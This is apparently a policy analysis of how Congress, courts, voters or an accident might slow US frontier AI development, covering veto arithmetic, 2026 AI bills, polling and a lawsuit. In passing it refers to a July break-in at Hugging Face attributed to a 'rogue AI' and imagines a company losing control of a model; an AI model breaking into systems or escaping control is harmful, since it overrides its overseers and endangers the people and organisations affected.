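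A year could be enough if the main powers want an agreement. Negotiators in Moscow finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, but this followed almost five years of formal talks, and they had already worked out what their instruments could detect. Talks on AI have barely reached that stage. The UN could help by getting countries to agree on what counts as a serious incident and how to test a model, which the United States and China would need to settle before they could negotiate a limit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

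## Could Congress, the courts or voters force a slowdown?

Trump can keep the United States out of an AI treaty by refusing to negotiate one, but he has less control at home. Congress can pass a law over his objections, a judge can order companies to stop work, and local voters can reject a data centre. People who wanted to slow AI tried all three in 2026. Their chances in Congress improved in November, when Democrats won both houses.

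### What Congress can do without the president

With everyone present, overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority of 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) wrote on the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. With those numbers, a united Democratic Party would still need 29 House Republicans (about one in six) and 11 Republican senators (about one in four) to override a veto. It would need four Republican senators to get most bills to the president at all, because ending a Senate debate takes 60 votes.

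In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it left in place a law that protects websites from liability for their users' posts, and Congress overrode him nine days later. Legislators have passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so they like to attach unrelated measures to it, as Republicans tried to do in late 2025 with preemption of state AI laws. A rule on testing models could become law this way, but a pause on training would be harder to attach because party leaders would hesitate to risk the defence bill for something so contested.

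Congress also controls federal spending. Legisletter's *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that would cancel Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws and bar officials from spending money on it. Withholding money can stop officials from acting, but a slowdown needs them to set limits and inspect companies, and Congress cannot make them do that by cutting their budget.

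Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena executives and demand documents such as the unpublished August framework. The hearings might uncover evidence that changes minds, but a committee cannot order a company to stop training a model.

### The bills of 2026

Six bills show the range of what legislators proposed for frontier AI.

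| Bill | What it would do | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill | Give the testing centre a basis in law and authorise its funding | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers report safety incidents | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Require safety plans, audits and incident reports, and allow emergency orders | Only under an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the ability to shut a model down, and let the government order it | Only for a model under such an order |
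| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Stop construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | Yes, gradually |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department has written rules | Yes |

Obernolte and Trahan developed their June draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those that have spent at least $10 billion would also need a licensed outside organisation to keep checking whether their precautions were adequate. (Both groups also have to pass a revenue test.)

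Most of this is disclosure and auditing, but the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and he would need a new finding to renew it. Repeated orders could delay one company for many months, though its competitors could carry on.

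Under Trump, a member of his own cabinet would hold this power. The bill would also restrain the administration, because federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process. The secretary would have to give written reasons and defend them at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court. Anthropic had no such procedure in June. The bill considers a model adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an official who expected enormous benefits could accept a great deal of risk.

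The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting two other officials. All three serve under the president, which The Next Web calls the catch in *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*.

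Only the two bills backed by Bernie Sanders would slow the industry without waiting for an emergency. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would leave existing data centres running, so it would limit the growth of computing power rather than stop training. The superintelligence bill, which Sanders introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is much stricter and would pause advanced AI until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process in place. The FRONTIER Act gives one new official 180 days to write three sets of rules, so a new department would probably need longer, and the pause would be a substantial slowdown.

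The permanent ban on superintelligence could cover some of today's models. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. If a regulator decided that some current models already qualify, the new department would have to supervise their destruction. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

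Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that even the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group worried about superintelligence, preferred "a more measured approach".

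The lighter bills have not made much progress either. The House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By 17 September, committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the new majority.

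### Did voters choose a slowdown?

Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the midterms. Hashim thinks it decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

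These findings can be reconciled, because someone can care deeply about AI and still vote for the party they always support. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it counted people worried about electricity bills along with people worried about losing control of AI.

Gage counts $44.4 million in campaign money from groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, against $27.9 million from groups that want lighter regulation. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. The election was so lopsided that many of them might have lost anyway, but the results may still make legislators less afraid of the industry's money.

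Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could make him doubt his advisers and the companies are toning down their opposition. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) is more cautious about the new majority, because the Democrats who won are very different from one another and agree on little. Trahan, who has more influence over the outcome than most, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. But guardrails like those in her own bill would let companies keep training new models in ordinary times.

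Voters had a more direct effect on data centres. After local votes against them, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity, Hashim reports. The president cannot veto a local ballot measure. If moratoria on that scale lasted for years, they could slow frontier AI more than any bill with a good chance of passing. Short moratoria would have much less effect, because companies could build elsewhere or use more of their existing chips for training.

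### Regulation is more popular than any particular slowdown

The most detailed recent poll comes from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties thought it was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans holding that view.

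About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. These answers show strong support for government action, but they don't show that eight in ten want more regulation, because the question was about aims, not laws. Only slightly under half gave the same importance to competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Competition with China, the most important argument in the White House, therefore matters much less to the public.

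Other pollsters have come closer to asking about a limit. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. However, superintelligent AI does not yet exist, so voters give up nothing by opposing it. People who say AI is moving too fast may want safety tests, job protection or a complete halt, and their answers might change if a pollster told them that a pause could reduce economic growth or help China.

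Public opinion also has little influence on Trump himself. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, but the Constitution bars him from running again. Voters can put more pressure on Republican legislators, who will face them in 2028 and whose votes Congress would need to override a veto.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a state court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had declined to endorse the Sanders ban seven weeks earlier.

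The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build general intelligence or superintelligence. The plaintiffs quote the companies' executives on the danger. They also argue that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

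The law helps the plaintiffs by letting a judge order a company to stop a practice before anyone proves damages. But they must first show that they have a right to sue, and since 2004 the law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for campaign groups to meet in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation could count as a loss the staff time it had spent responding to a practice that threatened its mission.

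It is harder to show that building a frontier model is unlawful or unfair. No statute forbids it. The companies can argue that California's legislators considered the danger and chose a disclosure law, so a judge should not impose a ban. An executive's warning that AI might destroy humanity is good evidence that the company knew of a risk, but it does not establish that training the next model breaks the law.

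A judge who agreed with the plaintiffs would still have to decide which models were too advanced and then supervise the companies, perhaps for years. California courts sometimes decline such cases when ruling on them would mean settling complex economic policy. The companies would appeal, and the Justice Department might support them, as it supported xAI in Colorado. Several of the companies are also defending the September suit, in which consumers accuse them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

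A court-ordered halt therefore looks unlikely. The case could matter more if it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, which might show Congress or the public more clearly what the companies know about their models.

### Would a major accident change policy?

Many people expect governments to act only after a disaster. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described how advocates prepare proposals long before most politicians are interested, and how a crisis can then give them a brief opportunity to get one adopted.

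American drug regulation followed this pattern. A bill to strengthen it had been stuck in Congress for four years when a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was a small test of the theory. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) described it as a "wake-up call", and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days. They had written it before the break-in made headlines, since the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, about a week earlier. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that another of that act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for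 a committee vote in September. But the committee's chair would not commit to a date, and the White House kept its voluntary framework.

This weak response does not reveal much about what would follow a catastrophe, because the break-in hurt nobody and most Americans could easily ignore it. An AI system that shut down hospitals or helped somebody start an epidemic would be far harder to ignore. It could frighten enough Republicans for Congress to override a veto, or persuade Trump to act himself.

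An accident can slow an industry without killing anyone if a regulator already has the power to halt the industry's work. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which caused no immediate deaths, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models, so after an AI accident officials would have to stretch an older law, as they did in June, or wait for Congress. Whether Congress creates an emergency power in 2027 therefore matters for what happens after any later accident.

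The response to a disaster would also depend on its cause. If an American company lost control of a model during training, the obvious remedy would be to stop similar training. If Chinese hackers used AI to black out a city, many officials would conclude that the United States needed better AI quickly. A disaster would make some government action much more likely, but officials would weigh a slowdown against tighter security, military retaliation and a direct government takeover of the most dangerous work.
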